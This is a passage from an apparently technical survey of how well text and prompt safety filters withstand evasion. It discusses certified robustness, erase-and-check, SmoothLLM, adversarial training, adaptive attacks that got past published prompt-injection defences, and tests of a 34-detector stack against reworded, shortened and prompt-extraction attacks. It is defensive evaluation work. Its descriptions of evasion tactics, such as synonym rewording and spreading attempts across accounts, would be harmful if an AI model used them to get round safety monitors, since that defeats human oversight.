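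*AdaptDel* deletes a larger share of words from longer texts, which increased the average certified range by more than half compared with earlier methods. On Yelp reviews, which average 134 words, the range was still only about one word, counting wrongly classified reviews as zero. Accuracy at choosing among five ratings was 57 percent, compared with 69 percent for an ordinary classifier.

The paper emphasizes that its certificates cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than earlier ones. This figure greatly exaggerates the advance, because every additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts. For a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about five more replaced words would account for the whole increase.

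Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid sampling. They train a classifier so that one character edit can reduce the winning label's lead by at most G. If the lead is g, the label stays the same for at least g/G edits, rounded down. On a set of news articles, 38.8 percent of texts were both correctly classified and certified against one edit, and 13.9 percent against two. Replacing "approve" with "accept" takes six edits, so a certificate for one or two doesn't cover it.

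Free paraphrase falls far outside these ranges because it changes most of the words. Extending the ranges would create another problem, since texts a few edits apart can have opposite meanings. A filter certified against any one-word change must give the same verdict on instructions to withhold a drug and to administer it. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues accept that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning. Certifying a filter against all paraphrases would first require a mathematical definition of paraphrase.

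### Certificates for prompt filters

A certificate can be more useful when the evader keeps a harmful prompt intact and adds text around it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a method called erase-and-check, which removes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If an evader has added up to 20 tokens at the end, one of the 21 versions is the original prompt, so the method catches the altered prompt whenever the filter would catch the original.

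If the added tokens can be anywhere, the number of versions to check grows quickly. Allowing for up to three extra tokens in a 100-token prompt takes 166,751 checks, and each check can raise a false alarm. The certificate gives no protection if the evader rewords the harmful request itself.

Other certificates depend on assumptions about how attacks behave. SmoothLLM changes random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once enough characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attack success rates decline gradually as more characters change, and proposes a bound that allows for a small chance that the attack still works. The new bound is more realistic, but it relies on measurements of known attacks, and a new attack may behave differently.

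Certified methods can also perform better in tests than their proofs guarantee. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report that their method reduced the success rate of one class of attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2 to 1.2 percent while keeping 94.1 percent of the model's usefulness on harmless prompts. Their certificate covers a limited number of changed tokens, and the 1.2 percent is a test result that it does not guarantee.

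### Trained classifiers and language-model judges

A trained classifier can learn what harmful items have in common, and a judge can follow written instructions about meaning. Both can therefore recognize items that resemble nothing on a list. Adversarial training tries to make a classifier harder to evade. The developer searches for altered items that the classifier gets wrong, adds them to the training data with the right labels, and repeats the process. In symbols, training looks for settings θ that minimize

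average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in C(x) of loss(θ; x′, y) ]

where y is the correct label for item x and C(x) is the set of altered versions that the developer considers. An evader can use a change outside C(x), or find a more effective version within it than the developer's search did.

Adaptive evaluations from 2025 give little reason to rely on any single defence. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) summarizes two of them. Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defences against malicious instructions hidden in data, and got past each one more than half the time. Nasr and colleagues reported attack success rates above 90 percent in tests of twelve published defences.

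Munirathinam also tested a similarity check that compares inputs with about 80 known attack phrases and uses a table of synonyms to allow for rewording. It caught 19 of 20 attacks in their original form, but none after they were reworded with synonyms missing from the table. The same software includes a trained classifier, but Munirathinam did not design changes to evade it, so the results don't show how much better it would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

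Developers often claim robustness without such a test. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) calls its guard model robust after testing it on a fixed set of attack prompts. Formal analysis has so far mostly exposed weaknesses. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) checked whether three classifiers would flag everything inside regions that represent toxic content, and found a counterexample in every region. These regions are ranges of numbers, so a counterexample may not correspond to any text a user could write.

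Judges and classifiers are still better at catching paraphrases, and a judge clearly beat an embedding filter in tests by Jaiswal and colleagues. But the miss rates of judges and classifiers are measured rather than guaranteed, and they can rise sharply when text is changed in new ways, as Dekoninck and colleagues found when they reworded test questions more heavily.

### Combining filters

An operator can run several filters and block an item if any of them flags it. For two filters, the combined miss rate is

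P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two filters each miss 10 percent of rewordings and their errors are independent, together they miss 1 percent. If the same rewordings get past both, they still miss 10 percent. Between these cases, the combined miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5 percent.

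Evaders make independent misses less likely because they look for changes that get past every filter. Two embedding filters trained on similar text may share a weakness. Once an evader finds a rewording that passes both, the filters' average miss rates no longer predict how often that evader will succeed.

Additional filters also cause more false alarms. Two filters that each flag 1 percent of harmless items will together flag between 1 and 2 percent. The operator could reduce false alarms to at most 1 percent by requiring both filters to agree, but if each filter independently missed 10 percent of harmful items, the combined system would miss 19 percent.

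Filters are less likely to fail together if they examine different things, such as the prompt, the answer, the source of a document or the user's history. Munirathinam's software records suspicious attempts from each source. In one test, after ten inputs just below the blocking threshold, it blocked a weaker one from the same source. Someone could avoid this by spreading attempts across accounts, but that takes more effort.

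Removing hazardous documents before training, as O'Brien and colleagues did, limits what a user can get from the model even after evading the other filters.

### A test of 34 detectors

In a July 2026 revision of the paper, Munirathinam tested whether a full set of detectors would catch attacks that one of them missed. The targeted detector looks for abrupt changes in writing style and does not score short texts. It caught all 20 attacks in their original form and none of the shortened versions. The full set of 34 detectors blocked all 20 shortened versions, and still blocked 14 when its semantic classifier was turned off.

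The semantic classifier flagged all 20 by itself, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The other detectors would have mattered only if an evader had also got past the classifier, but the changes in this test targeted only the style detector.

The run without the classifier is more informative about layering. Of the four remaining detectors, two flagged eight of the 20 attacks each, and two flagged three each. If their errors were independent, all four would have missed about 26 percent of the attacks (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.85), or about five. They missed six, which is close, but 20 attacks are too few to show that the errors were independent.

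Even if the 20 attempts count as independent trials, catching all of them shows only that the miss rate is below about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For the stack without its classifier, the upper bound is about 51 percent. Both bounds apply only to short attacks like those in the test.

The stack did worse on a set of longer business documents, again with the classifier off. It caught 22 of 30 documents with hidden, reworded instructions and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 clean ones. It caught all 18 attempts to steal data, misuse tools or change the model's role, but only one of six attempts to reveal the operator's private instructions. Munirathinam plans a larger test that targets five layers in turn, with 100 pairs of original and altered attacks for each layer.

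### Choosing a filter

The choice of filter depends on what the operator can inspect, how many false alarms they can accept and how much harm a miss would cause. If one miss could be catastrophic, none of these filters is enough on its own, and the operator also needs to limit what the model can do or who can use it.

| Operator's access | Tolerable false alarms | Cost of a miss | Suitable filter |
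|---|---|---|---|
| Private list on a server, where only exact copies matter | Almost none | Low | Cryptographic hashes, or a keyed Bloom filter if memory is short |
| Uploaded images and human reviewers | Some, since reviewers check each match | High | Perceptual hash with a fairly loose threshold, or a property-preserving hash for a very short list |
| A text classifier that the operator can retrain, where small edits are the main concern | Some, because certification lowers accuracy | Moderate | Certified classifier |
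| Prompts only, with heavy traffic | Under 1 percent | Moderate | Similarity list for known attacks plus a trained classifier |
| Prompts, answers and account history | A few percent | High | Trained classifier, a judge that reads the answers, and limits on repeated attempts |
| All training data before release | Many, if deleting harmless documents costs little | Very high, since nobody can recall released weights | Broad list of terms, plus a classifier that also checks documents without those terms |
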